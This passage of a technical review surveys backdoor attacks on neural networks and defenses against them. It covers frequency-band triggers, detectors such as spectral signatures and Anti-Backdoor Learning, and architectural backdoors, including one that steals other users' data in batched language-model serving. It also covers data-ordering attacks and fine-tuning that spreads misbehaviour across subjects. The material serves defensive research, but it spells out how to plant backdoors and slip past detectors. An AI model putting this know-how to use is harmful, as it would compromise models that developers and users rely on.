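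Prodhan and colleagues then restricted the trigger to one band at a time, without retraining the models. The test therefore measures which bands activate a backdoor the model has already learned, not which bands a network learns fastest. The second column converts their measure of image quality into a typical change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Band | Typical pixel change | InstructBLIP | LLaVA | BLIP-2 |
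|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.8 | 50.4% | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| Middle | 1.3 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| High | 1.1 | 3.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Prodhan and colleagues conclude that the backdoors respond mainly to low frequencies. However, the low-band trigger was about eight times larger than the high-band one, because the attack blends in a fixed share of the second picture's amplitudes and most of a natural picture's amplitude is in the low band. In a separate test on InstructBLIP, reducing that share from 15% to 5% cut the typical pixel change from about 10 levels to 6 and the success rate from 84.4% to 31.6%. A trigger that changed pixels by only one level might therefore have failed in any band.

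Blurring the images reduced the attack's success rate for InstructBLIP on Flickr8k only from 99.8% to 75.9%, but for LLaVA the rate fell from 98.4% to 8.5%. The LLaVA result fits poorly with the low-frequency explanation, because blur removes mainly high frequencies and a backdoor that responds to low ones should survive it. LLaVA's backdoor may depend on several frequency bands together, or blur may disturb its image encoder in some other way.

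Detection also varied with the model. Beatrix, which looks for unusual correlations inside a network, separated clean images from triggered ones almost perfectly for BLIP-2 but did little better than chance for LLaVA.

### Whether the favoured band depends on the data

FTrojan worked best at high frequencies and FreqDoor at low ones, but the two experiments differ in model, trigger size and whether the network was retrained for each band. A better test keeps the network and its training fixed and changes only the data.

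In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) made four sets of synthetic images with four classes each. In every set, one class contained waves from a single frequency band, which was different in each set, and the other classes contained waves from at least three bands. ResNet-18 learned to recognize the single-band class first every time, even when that band was the highest. On ten classes of ImageNet, it learned zebras and hummingbirds fastest. The zebra images had unusually strong middle and high frequencies, and the hummingbird images were unusually weak at almost every frequency.

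In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that models rely strongly on low frequencies in tasks that depend on texture, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They removed one frequency band at a time from the test images and measured the loss of accuracy. ResNet-50 relied mostly on a few of the lowest bands for the texture tasks, but relied on the bands more evenly for CIFAR-10, where shape matters more.

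They then removed low frequencies from the training and test images and trained new networks. Accuracy rose by up to 10% on the texture tasks, including from 84% to 88% on the tissue samples, but by only 0.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10. The low frequencies were therefore a shortcut, since the networks had made little use of finer patterns that predicted the labels better. Şirin and colleagues suggest that the low frequencies carry a few easily learned background features, such as shading and camera effects.

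Image size does not explain the difference. The CIFAR-10 images were much smaller than the others, but when the researchers shrank the ground and tissue images, the networks relied even more on the lowest band. A skew towards low frequencies isn't always a shortcut. Networks that classified galaxies and satellite images showed the same skew, but removing those frequencies reduced their accuracy by about 1%.

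Such a skew could help an attacker who can change only the inputs. Fog, which alters mainly low frequencies, reduced accuracy on the texture tasks by up to 70%. Training without the low frequencies recovered up to 40%. An attacker who knew that a network classified textures could guess, without seeing its weights, that coarse changes would reduce its accuracy the most.

Pretraining can also affect which frequencies a model uses. Şirin and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, to classify types of ground. It relied heavily on the four lowest frequency bands and lost accuracy when they removed low frequencies. DINOv3, which was trained on images alone, kept its accuracy when they removed the first few bands. If the encoders in FreqDoor's models resemble CLIP, they may pass on little high-frequency information. The backdoor could then make little use of high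 frequencies, because the attacker trained only the component that receives the encoder's output. Nobody has tested this explanation.

He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, use a formula from earlier work by Pinson and colleagues that shows how the data can determine the order of learning. For a convolutional network, it gives the growth of the network's reliance on image frequency j as

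d|R_j|²/dt = c · |R_j|² · |Φ_j| · (s − a)

R_j is the strength of frequency j in the network's filters, and Φ_j is its strength in a pattern that distinguishes the average images of the classes. The number s is how strongly the data contain that pattern, a is how much of it the network has already learned, and c is a constant. The formula has no term that favours low frequencies as such. Networks often learn low frequencies first because these usually dominate the differences between classes in natural images.

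An attacker can change Φ_j by adding the same wave to many images with the target label. The wave remains in the class average, while unrelated details at that frequency largely cancel out. Even a faint trigger can then become a dominant difference between classes if it lies in a frequency band where natural images contain little signal.

### Spectral bias or sensitivity to image frequencies

Spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn low frequencies first, concerns response frequency, which is the rate at which a network's output changes with its input. As He and colleagues warn, the same order need not hold for image frequencies.

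A weighted sum of pixels can detect either trigger in the four-pixel example, so both allow a low response frequency. What matters for spectral bias is the trigger's strength. Xu and colleagues point out that a function with strong high response frequencies can change greatly when its input changes slightly. Detecting a faint trigger requires such a steep function, but detecting a strong one doesn't. Spectral bias should therefore favour strong triggers over faint ones in every band, but it gives no reason to prefer coarse triggers to fine ones.

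Models' tendency to learn low-frequency functions first may help explain why backdoors are easy to learn in general. *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024) compares response frequencies in language models, where image frequency plays no part. The function connecting the trigger to the attacker's answer had a lower response frequency than the function for the ordinary task, and the models learned it faster.

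The image experiments support a different explanation for the choice of band. Networks respond to whichever image frequencies best distinguish the classes in their training data, and attackers benefit from bands where their trigger stands out from natural variation. The results from the retrained FTrojan networks and the synthetic classes both fit this explanation. FreqDoor's band test cannot distinguish between the explanations, because it involved no retraining and used triggers of different sizes.

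An experiment that varied image frequency and response frequency separately could decide. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, did half of this. They left images of two handwritten digits unchanged and added a wave to their numerical labels:

ψ(x) = sin(k‖x‖)

where ‖x‖ is the length of the list of pixel values and k sets the response frequency. When k was low, the network quickly learned the false wave, and its performance on correctly labelled images suffered. When k was high, it learned the true labels first and the wave only later.

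The full experiment would add either a coarse or a fine pattern to the training images at eight strengths, scaled so that both patterns stood out equally from natural variation. Under a threshold rule, images with the four highest strengths would get the target label and the rest would keep their own labels. Under an alternating rule, images with the odd-numbered strengths would get the target label. Both rules assign the target label to half the strengths, but as strength increases, the correct answer switches once under the threshold rule and seven times under the alternating rule.

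Researchers would train a new network for each of the four combinations and count the steps it needed to learn the rule. If the network has spectral bias, the alternating rule should take longer to learn with either pattern. If it has a built-in preference for certain image frequencies, one pattern should take longer than the other under the same rule. None of the backdoor studies above varied the rule in this way.

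## Measurements of which training examples are learned first

If a trigger is an easy feature, the network should fit the poisoned examples sooner than the clean ones. The poisoned examples should also lie close together in the network's internal feature space, because they all share the pattern it uses to classify them. Defenders have built detectors based on both effects. Tests for unlearnable examples rely on a similar idea but judge a whole data set, whereas a backdoor defender has to find a few poisoned examples among many clean ones.

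### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and tracked the average loss on clean and poisoned images separately. The loss on the poisoned images fell faster in all nine cases. In six, it was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training data).

A defender doesn't know which images are poisoned, and deleting those with low loss is not enough. Some poisoned images keep a high loss, and some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. After about 20 epochs, many clean images have a low loss too. Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore widens the gap between the two groups and then uses only the most suspicious images:

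1. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, training minimizes sign(ℓ − 0.5)·ℓ, where ℓ is the loss on one image. This lowers the loss while it is above 0.5 and raises it again when it falls below. The loss on clean images stays near the threshold, while the network learns the trigger so quickly that the poisoned images tend to fall through.
2. The defender sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. In CIFAR-10 that is 500 images, although 5,000 are poisoned.
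3. For the other 80 epochs, training lowers the loss on the remaining 99% and raises it on the 1%.

At least 4,500 poisoned images stay in the training set, so the last step has to cancel their effect. The poisoned images all pair the same trigger with the same label, so training the network away from that label on a few hundred of them weakens the connection for the rest.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, while the best of three earlier defenses reduced it to 20.4%. Clean accuracy was 84.8%, slightly higher than without a defense. Part of the drop in attack success may come from random cropping and similar distortions, which weaken backdoors. Li and colleagues used them with every defense but not for the undefended models.

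The method did worse against a trigger that blends a second picture into the whole image. This attack still succeeded 16% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 25% on traffic signs, and Li and colleagues suspect this is because clean images contain similar patterns. Even with half of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the method cut the success rate of a simple patch to 5% and the rates of three other triggers to between 16% and 27%. With 70% poisoned, two of the four attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time.

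### Backdoors that networks learn late

In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found that the assumption that networks learn poisoned images first holds for strong backdoors but can fail for weak ones. They weakened backdoors with cover samples, which are training images that contain the trigger but keep their correct label. These give the network conflicting evidence about what the trigger means. Networks then fitted the clean images first, and their internal features hardly separated the poisoned images from the clean ones.

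Every earlier defense in the comparison let at least one of three test attacks succeed more than 60% of the time. Guo and colleagues' defense kept all three below 10%, using ten verified clean images per class. It handles weak backdoors by ignoring any training image that looks more like the clean images of another class than those of its own, and strong ones by making the network unlearn images whose features lie far from those of the clean images.

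Even with a strong backdoor, some clean images have a loss as low as that of the poisoned ones, so no fixed threshold separates them exactly. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) therefore train a reference network to learn the backdoor and little else. They train an ordinary network, take the half of the data with the lowest loss, and train a new network on that half while making it unlearn the rest. Repeating the split with each new version of the network further increases the share of poisoned images in the low-loss half.

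After about ten rounds, the method flags an example as poisoned if the reference network gives its label a probability above 50%. This also flags many clean images of the attacker's target class. The method recovers them using the reference network from the first round, which still recognizes ordinary images. A final network trained on the remaining data had an attack success rate below 2% in the worst case. But most tests used a poison fraction of 10%, which suits a method that needs a strong backdoor.

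Another defense has a side branch of the network learn the backdoor so that the main network doesn't. According to *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), the branch learns the backdoor faster when the poison fraction is higher. When the attack is weak, the branch also learns some easy clean features, which makes the main network somewhat less accurate.

### Spectral signatures

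The other trace, clustering, can be detected without watching the training process. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) train a network on the suspect data and record its internal features for every image with a given label. They subtract the average and find the direction in which the features vary most. Each image's score is the square of its position along that direction. They remove the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as they think could be poisoned, and train a new network on the rest.

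In an invented example, 100 images are labelled "bird", and each is described by two internal features. There are 45 clean images at (1, 0), 45 clean images at (−1, 0) and ten poisoned images at (0, 5). The average is (0, 0.5). The variance is 0.9 along the first feature and 2.25 along the second, so the second is the main direction. Each image's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction, which is (−0.5)² = 0.25 for clean images and 4.5² = 20.25 for poisoned ones. Removing the 15 images with the highest scores removes all ten poisoned images and five clean ones.

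Suppose the network responds less to the trigger, so that the poisoned images lie at (0, 2). The variance along the second feature drops to 0.36, and the first feature becomes the main direction. The clean images then score 1 and the poisoned ones 0, so the defender removes 15 clean images and keeps all the poisoned ones.

In this example, detection works if the squared distance between the clean and poisoned averages is more than σ²/ε, where σ² is the variance of the clean images along the first feature and ε is the poisoned share of images with that label. Tran and colleagues prove that a squared distance of 6σ²/ε is enough in general, if neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. With a quarter as much poison, the averages must be twice as far apart to meet either threshold.

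"Spectral" here refers to the spectrum of the covariance matrix, the list of variances along its main directions. It is unrelated to spectral bias or image frequencies.

Tran and colleagues tested small triggers, such as a single pixel, on CIFAR-10. In their main results with 500 poisoned images, the backdoors succeeded at least about 90% of the time, and at most seven poisoned images remained after removal. The retrained networks misclassified triggered images about as often as networks trained on clean data. With 250 poisoned images, more remained when the backdoor was weaker. For example, 57 remained for a backdoor with a 74% success rate and 24 for one with 83%, but none for those above 97%. The method failed when applied to raw pixels, so it depends on the network amplifying the trigger.

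### Spectral signatures on other triggers and models

Results on other attacks have been mixed. Li and colleagues compared spectral signatures with activation clustering, which splits each class's features into two groups and flags the smaller one as suspect. Both methods detected the poisoned examples well in two of six attacks but poorly in the other four, most of which spread their triggers over the whole image.

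How well spectral signatures detect backdoors also depends on the settings. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested models that summarize computer code, and varied the number of main directions, the model that supplied the features and the share of examples removed. The usual settings were not the best in two thirds of the attack scenarios. In one scenario, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time with the usual settings, but only 4.29% of the time with better ones.

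Le and colleagues also found that the share of poison a filter removes is a poor indicator of how well it protects the model. This is probably because poisoning 1% of the data was enough for a 100% attack success rate, so a filter can remove most of a larger amount and still leave enough for the attack to work.

Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Poisoning*, tried the method on spiking neural networks, whose units exchange brief pulses over time. The inputs came from cameras that record each change in brightness as a separate event. The trigger changed only the timing of the events, and the attackers left all labels correct. The researchers measured detection by the chance that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Detection was perfect (1.00) for two of the six combinations of data set and network and ranged from 0.26 to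 0.83 for the other four.

A backdoor can work perfectly without leaving a clear spectral signature. On handwritten digits, a trigger that squeezed all events into one short burst succeeded 100% of the time against both a convolutional network and a transformer. At a threshold set to flag 1% of clean examples, spectral signatures detected all of the poison in the convolutional network and none in the transformer. Riaño and colleagues say that six combinations are too few to establish why. A simple detector that used event timing directly found at least 93% of the poison in every case, but they had designed it with these triggers in mind.

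Spectral signatures and activation clustering are still used as a first filter. In *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026), for instance, many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each uses both methods to pick out suspicious examples, which then help the server remove backdoors from the finished model.

### Backdoor learning curves

The methods so far look for poison in a given model. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, asked instead what makes a model quick to absorb a backdoor. They trained classifiers to minimize

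L_clean(w) + β·L_poison(w) + λ‖w‖²

Here w stands for the weights, L_clean and L_poison are the losses on the clean and poisoned examples, and λ sets the strength of regularization, a penalty on large weights that keeps the learned rule simple. Raising β from 0 to 1 brings in the poison gradually. The backdoor learning curve shows how the loss on triggered test inputs, measured against the attacker's label, falls as β rises. "Quickly" means at a low β, not early in training.

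To compare models, they convert the slope at the start of the curve into a number between −1 and 1:

θ = −(2/π) · arctan(dL/dβ at β = 0)

A value near 0 means that a little poison has no effect, and a value near 1 means that the loss falls very steeply.

For simple classifiers on two-class tasks, the curves fell faster with weaker regularization, more poison, and larger or more visible triggers. Linear classifiers needed larger weights to learn the backdoor, and strong regularization prevents weights from growing that large. At some settings, a classifier was accurate on clean images but did not learn the backdoor, though there were fewer such settings with stronger triggers. A developer can compute θ for these classifiers without training each one on poisoned data, so θ could help them choose settings.

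Cinà and colleagues also trained two image networks, starting from pretrained weights, on ten classes of photographs. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Network | Epochs | 5% poison | 15% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 41.6% | 88.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 52.6% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 72.0% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 80.7% | 95.1% |

The attack succeeded more often with the larger network and with longer training, mostly when there was little poison. But the smaller networks were slightly less accurate on clean images, and none of the networks was safe. The slope was not a useful warning either. For ResNet-18 after ten epochs, the slope estimated with a small step in β was 0.9955 at both poison fractions, although the attack succeeded 41.6% of the time at one and 88.0% at the other.

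### Telling a backdoor from a natural feature

All these detectors look for something unusual about the poison. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nothing distinguishes a backdoor from an ordinary feature without some assumption about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto training photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of another animal then pushed the model towards "cat". Someone could have collected the same data honestly, by photographing cats in hats.

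A model can have a backdoor that nobody planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of a fish made a model trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs classify the picture as "tennis ball". A detector would have to reject planted features without rejecting natural ones like this, although both affect the model in the same way.

Every defense therefore relies on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Spectral signatures, for example, assume that poisoned and clean examples separate in the network's features. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define g(k) as the model's average output for the correct training label on examples with a certain feature, when exactly k training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of one more example:

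s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Adding one more photograph of a rare dog breed noticeably improves a model's recognition of that breed, while adding one more picture with sky in it changes very little. The assumption is that when the training set contains a given share of the poisoned examples, adding one more has a larger effect than adding one more example of any other feature that is as common as the poison in the full data.

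They reason that in a successful backdoor, the trigger goes from having no effect on the model's output to controlling it, so g must rise steeply somewhere. If another feature were stronger, it would be a better trigger, and nothing would make a detector flag the planted trigger first.

To measure strength, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the networks' output from which training images were present. The formulas show how much each image helps the networks classify every other one. Poisoned images help one another a great deal, so the detector searches for the group with the strongest mutual support. An exact search would take too long, so the detector runs many approximate searches and scores each image by how often it appears in the resulting groups.

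The researchers usually removed the 10% of images with the highest scores and retrained. In eight settings, the retrained networks classified 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly, up from 11% to 76% before the removal. Accuracy on clean images fell by about two or three percentage points. With spectral signatures, accuracy on triggered images was 31% or less in three settings. An earlier method, which assumes that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones, did slightly better than the new detector in six settings but worse in the other two.

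The assumption failed at first in one setting with 5% poison. A random half of the data already contained more than 1,200 poisoned images, so one more made no difference and the measured strength was almost zero. Using 30% of the data instead of half solved the problem. A defender who doesn't know the poison fraction might have to try several subset sizes and train a large set of networks for each. The detector also removes images from an unpoisoned data set, because it finds strong features regardless of their origin.

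### What a hidden trigger costs the attacker

A trigger that is harder to learn is also harder to spot, but it usually needs more poisoned examples, which is consistent with the budget laws. Li and colleagues call this tradeoff a basic weakness of backdoors, since needing many poisoned examples defeats much of the attack's purpose.

An attacker who adds more poison also loses some of the concealment gained from a weaker trigger. Li and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned examples drops faster when there are more of them. Detection by spectral signatures depends on the share of poisoned examples multiplied by the squared distance between the poisoned and clean groups. Seddik and Seddik's law for linear classifiers contains the same kind of product, so in that model an attacker who uses more poison instead of a stronger trigger may be no harder to detect.

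Cover samples let a backdoor avoid early detection while keeping some of its effect, but the attacker has to supply them too. In the tests of the decoy branch, one attack added the trigger to a further 20% of the training images and kept their labels correct. The trade-off between avoiding detection and keeping the backdoor effective also depends on where the defender looks. In the tests with spiking networks, the same trigger was equally successful in two networks, but spectral signatures detected it in only one.

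The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on the clean examples they are mixed with. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples can fail to plant a backdoor alone but plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. If every example contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, the data contain no evidence that the behaviour depends on the trigger. Clean examples provide that evidence by pairing similar inputs that lack the trigger with normal behaviour. A defender who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

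## Experiments in which the attacker alters the architecture or the data order

The attacks described so far exploit an inductive bias the network already has. An attacker who supplies the code that defines a network, or who controls the order of its training examples, can change the bias itself. These attacks leave no poisoned examples for detectors such as spectral signatures to find.

### A backdoor without weights

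An ordinary backdoor lies in a network's weights, whether the attacker poisoned the training data or edited the weights directly. A developer who distrusts a downloaded model can therefore remove such a backdoor by retraining the same architecture from scratch on clean data. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that retraining does not remove a backdoor that is part of the architecture.

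In one experiment, the attacker gave an image network a second path from the input image to a late layer, bypassing the learned layers in between. A fixed calculation on this path responds to the trigger, a small checkerboard in the corner of the image. It outputs almost nothing for ordinary images, but when the checkerboard is present, it outputs a number large enough to override the result of the learned layers. The calculation contains no weights, so training cannot change it.

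The path has to start at the raw image because the attacker cannot predict, before training, how a layer will represent a checkerboard. The calculation also has to stay inactive on ordinary images, or training will adjust the surrounding weights to cancel its effect. An early version that responded to a white patch, which natural photographs sometimes contain, worked less well than one that required black and white pixels close together.

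In the main test, the attackers backdoored VGG-11 networks by poisoning the data, editing the weights or changing the architecture. The defenders then reset all the weights and trained the networks on clean photographs of 12 celebrities. The trigger then affected the networks with data or weight backdoors no more than a network that had never had a backdoor. With the architectural backdoor, the trigger cut accuracy to the level of guessing, about an eighth of the accuracy on clean photographs, and one network labelled every triggered example "Will Smith". The architectural backdoor also reduced accuracy on clean photographs somewhat.

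Partial retraining gave a similar result. The researchers continued training traffic-sign networks on signs from another country. The network with edited weights lost its backdoor within one pass through the data, and the poisoned network lost its gradually, but the architectural backdoor remained.

This attacker could make the network fail but could not choose its answer, because the extra signal fed into layers that treat all classes alike. In the 2023 version of the paper, Bober-Irizar and colleagues connected the signal to a single output instead. After full retraining, the network gave the attacker's chosen answer 100% of the time, but its unusual-looking output layer would be easier to spot.

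They also searched automatically for backdoored architectures made of ordinary building blocks. The backdoors they found were weak, and further training removed them within a few passes through the data. The only exceptions had triggers that cannot occur in real images, such as negative pixel values. This fits Manoj and Blum's theorem, in which backdoors depend on capacity the model doesn't need for natural data.

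### Identical weights with and without a backdoor

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, extended the method to any trigger pattern by building the detector from fixed logical operations. In one of their constructions, the network computes

f*(x) = f(x) · (1 − d(x))

where f(x) is the list of class scores from the ordinary network and d(x) is the detector's output, 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose an image gets scores of 2, 5 and 1 for three classes. Without the trigger the scores stay as they are, and the second class wins. With it, all three become 0 and the network has no preference.

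Since the detector outputs 0 on all clean training data, it does not affect training. Langford and colleagues trained networks with and without backdoors from the same random starting point, and the final weights were identical to the last bit. All twelve types of backdoor they built succeeded 100% of the time.

The experiment gives unusually clean evidence about cause, because the data, the weights and the behaviour on ordinary images are all the same, so only the architecture can explain the difference. But the bias is extreme. Enough informative data can outweigh simplicity bias, whereas here every rule the network can learn contains the backdoor. Even training on correctly labelled images with the trigger would not remove it, because multiplying the scores by 0 also removes the gradients that would correct the weights. The experiment shows that an architecture can be enough to create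 a backdoor, but it does not measure how much ordinary biases contribute to backdoors planted through data.

The attacker only needs a developer to reuse the attacker's code for the network, and developers often copy network definitions from public repositories. The attacker does not need to see the training data, change the weights or run any code on the developer's machine.

### Inspecting the graph

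A model's graph is the list of its operations and the connections between them. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggested rejecting any architecture whose graph connects the input directly to the output. Langford and colleagues found this rule too narrow, because a detector can also read the network's final scores or the features of a frozen pretrained network. The attacker can interpret the input, scores and features without knowing the learned weights. Only a few operations in a typical network handle such data, so a defender can trace the data and check what happens to it.

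Some harmless networks also look suspicious. Langford and colleagues point to part of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, that closely resembles a backdoor. Banning particular operations wouldn't help either, because the researchers' random search found 1,067 exact ways to build one basic logic gate from four standard operations.

Reading the code is also an unreliable way to find backdoors. In one study, 11 students and researchers had two minutes to examine each network definition, knowing that it might contain a backdoor. They found the backdoor in 37% of the backdoored definitions and wrongly suspected one in 40% of the clean ones. Langford and colleagues describe these results as anecdotal because there were so few participants.

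Another defense adds small trainable layers before and after the network. The first layer changes the image in a way the attacker could not have foreseen, so the fixed detector may no longer respond to its trigger. In tests by Langford and colleagues, the added layers disrupted the backdoors with little loss of accuracy.

In their survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) recommend automatically comparing the graph of the finished model with the intended architecture. The comparison takes little computation and finds obvious additions, but it often misses a detector whose parts are spread over many layers. The defender also has to inspect the graph after compilation, because in an attack called ImpNet, a tampered compiler (the program that translates a model into a form that runs efficiently) adds the backdoor, so the source code looks clean. Formal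 proofs that a model has no backdoor are possible for small networks, but according to the survey they become impractical beyond about ten million weights.

It is unclear whether anyone has used such a backdoor in a real attack. A commercial scanner has labelled some models on Hugging Face, a large public repository, as containing architectural backdoors. Childress and colleagues call these cases suspected because no public analysis has shown that a trigger activates the backdoors, but elsewhere in their survey they call similar findings confirmed.

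Some backdoors leave no trace in the model's computational graph. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors in a large class of networks so that the backdoored and honest models are statistically almost indistinguishable, even to someone who sees every weight. The backdoor lets its owner find, for any input, a very different input that the network maps to nearly the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can do this in a reasonable time. This attacker has to train the model, whereas an architectural backdoor works even if the victim does all the training.

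### Models that serve several users in one batch

Companies that run models for many users often process several requests together in a batch to use the hardware more efficiently. Each answer should depend only on that user's request. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) showed that a backdoored architecture can break this separation. When the attacker sends a request containing the trigger, the model moves information between the attacker's place in the batch and another user's.

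One version of the attack gives the attacker another user's answer, and a second replaces that answer with one the attacker controls. Both work every time once the detector responds, because the architecture copies the data. A third version pushes the model's internal features in a chosen direction. Küchler and colleagues used it to make three small language models repeat the user's question, which an attacker could then steal with the first version. With the best choice of layer, the models repeated the question 88%, 100% and 99% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% without the attack. The attacker cannot choose who shares the batch, so targeting a particular person is difficult.

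Küchler and colleagues also built a check that can prove a graph keeps users' data separate. It numbers the users and tracks their data through every operation, recording for each value only the lowest and highest numbers among the users who could have influenced it. A value that depends on user 2 alone has the label (2, 2). If an operation combines it with data from user 5, the result gets the label (2, 5), and the different numbers show that data has been mixed. Later operations can only lower the first number or raise the second, so the two can never match again. The model passes if both numbers in each output's label match the user that output belongs to.

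Küchler and colleagues ran the check on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 safe and found that 269 mixed data between users. The mixing came from a standard operation, not a backdoor. This operation compresses numbers using the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. They think this leak may be difficult to exploit. The other 1,050 files received neither verdict, because the check works only if it has a rule for every operation in the model and can fix the data sizes in advance.

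Checking even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes, but each proof covers only one set of input sizes. A backdoor could be active only at other sizes, so the operator has to check every version in use. The check also cannot detect the earlier architectural backdoors, because they change only the answer to the request that contains the trigger, and that answer still depends on only one user's data.

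### Why the order of the data matters

An attacker can also leave the architecture alone and change the order of the training data. SGD trains on small batches, so developers normally shuffle the examples to make each batch roughly representative of the whole data set. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021), the attacker replaces this random order with a chosen one.

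For a small learning rate η, the weights after one pass through N batches are approximately

θ_end = θ_start − η Σ_j g_j + η² Σ_j Σ_{k<j} H_j g_k

Here g_j is the gradient of batch j at the starting weights, and H_j measures how that gradient changes as the weights move. Only the second sum depends on the batch order, because each batch's gradient is computed at weights that earlier batches have already moved.

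In an invented case, a model has one weight, which starts at 0. Half of the training examples pull it towards +1 and half towards −1, and each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance. The best compromise is 0. If the two kinds alternate, the weight stays within 0.1 of 0. If 50 examples of the first kind come before 50 of the second, the weight climbs to 0.99 and then falls to −0.99, so the first half of the data has almost no effect on the final weight.

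Shumailov and colleagues' attacker does not know the network. During the first pass through the data, the attacker only watches the examples and trains a surrogate model on them. After that, the attacker sorts the data by the surrogate's loss, for example from easy to hard. One version of the attack changes the order of whole batches, and the other regroups individual examples into new batches. The table gives test accuracy in percent at each network's best point in training, and the ranges cover four ways of sorting.

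| Order of the training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.5 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| Batches reordered, same batches in every pass | 78.2–79.7 | 51.5–54.0 | 90.4–91.8 |
| Batches reordered, new random batches in every pass | 89.4–90.3 | 72.4–74.9 | 90.1–91.0 |
| Examples regrouped, data recorded once | 26.1–31.0 | 18.0–31.4 | 56.5–89.2 |

Regrouping did by far the most damage. On the image data, the figures in the last row come from the first pass, before the attack started. Accuracy then fell almost to chance. The CIFAR-10 networks used Adam and the others used SGD, so the weakness is not limited to one optimizer. It does not require a large network either, since sorted data also kept a linear regression with two parameters from converging to the right answer.

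Reordering whole batches isolates the effect of order better, but gives weaker evidence that order matters. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 11 or 12 percentage points when the attacker reused the same batches, but by only about one point when the batches were new in each pass. Reusing batches also repeated the same random crops and rotations, which normally vary between passes. Much of the larger loss may therefore come from repetition rather than order.

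Only the version that reorders batches provides evidence about inductive bias. With reordered batches, the CIFAR-10 networks still fitted more than 99% of the training data but did worse on new images, so the attack had led them to a different rule that fits. With regrouped examples, they fitted less than a quarter of the training data. This failure to learn is useful to a saboteur, but it doesn't show which of several fitting rules a network tends to learn.

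The damage can last. When the attacker reordered batches only in the tenth pass, accuracy was still three points lower after the hundredth.

### Backdoors from clean examples

Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors without showing the network any triggered images. SGD updates the network using only a batch's total gradient, and different batches can have similar gradients. The attacker calculates the gradient that a poisoned batch would produce, samples 300 random selections of clean images, and trains the network on the one whose gradient is closest. This goes beyond reordering, because the attacker chooses which clean examples the network sees and can repeat some of them.

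When the trigger was a pattern covering the whole image, the attack on a VGG16 network succeeded 91% of the time if the attacker could compute the network's own gradients. With only a surrogate model, it succeeded between 49% and 68% of the time, depending on the batch size. Ordinary poisoned data succeeded more than 99% of the time. When the trigger was nine white lines, the attack succeeded 34% of the time with the network's own gradients and 18% with a surrogate. The rate was 11% for a network that had received random clean data. The attacks that used only clean examples hardly changed accuracy on clean images, whereas poisoned data lowered it from 80% to 73% at the smallest batch size.

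Such an attacker has to control part of the system that delivers the data, such as the storage or the loading software, and keep that control during training. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers document the source of the randomness in their batches so that others can verify the order.

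## Fine-tuning experiments on language models

Developers often adapt a trained language model to a new purpose by fine-tuning it, or continuing its training on a smaller data set. The new data may come from contractors, public collections or other models, so an attacker may be able to influence them. Shah and colleagues could rank their synthetic coordinates by simplicity, but nobody can rank all the rules a language model might learn. Researchers instead fine-tune a model on a narrow subject and test it on others to observe directly how it tends to generalize.

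Suppose every training example shows an assistant writing code with security flaws. A model can fit these examples by learning either to write flawed code or to act like an assistant that wishes its users harm. The second rule would change its answers on every subject. Both rules fit the examples, just as both shape and position fit the pictures of stars and moons. If models tend to learn the broader rule, an attacker can change their behaviour on many subjects with data about one.

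### Emergent misalignment

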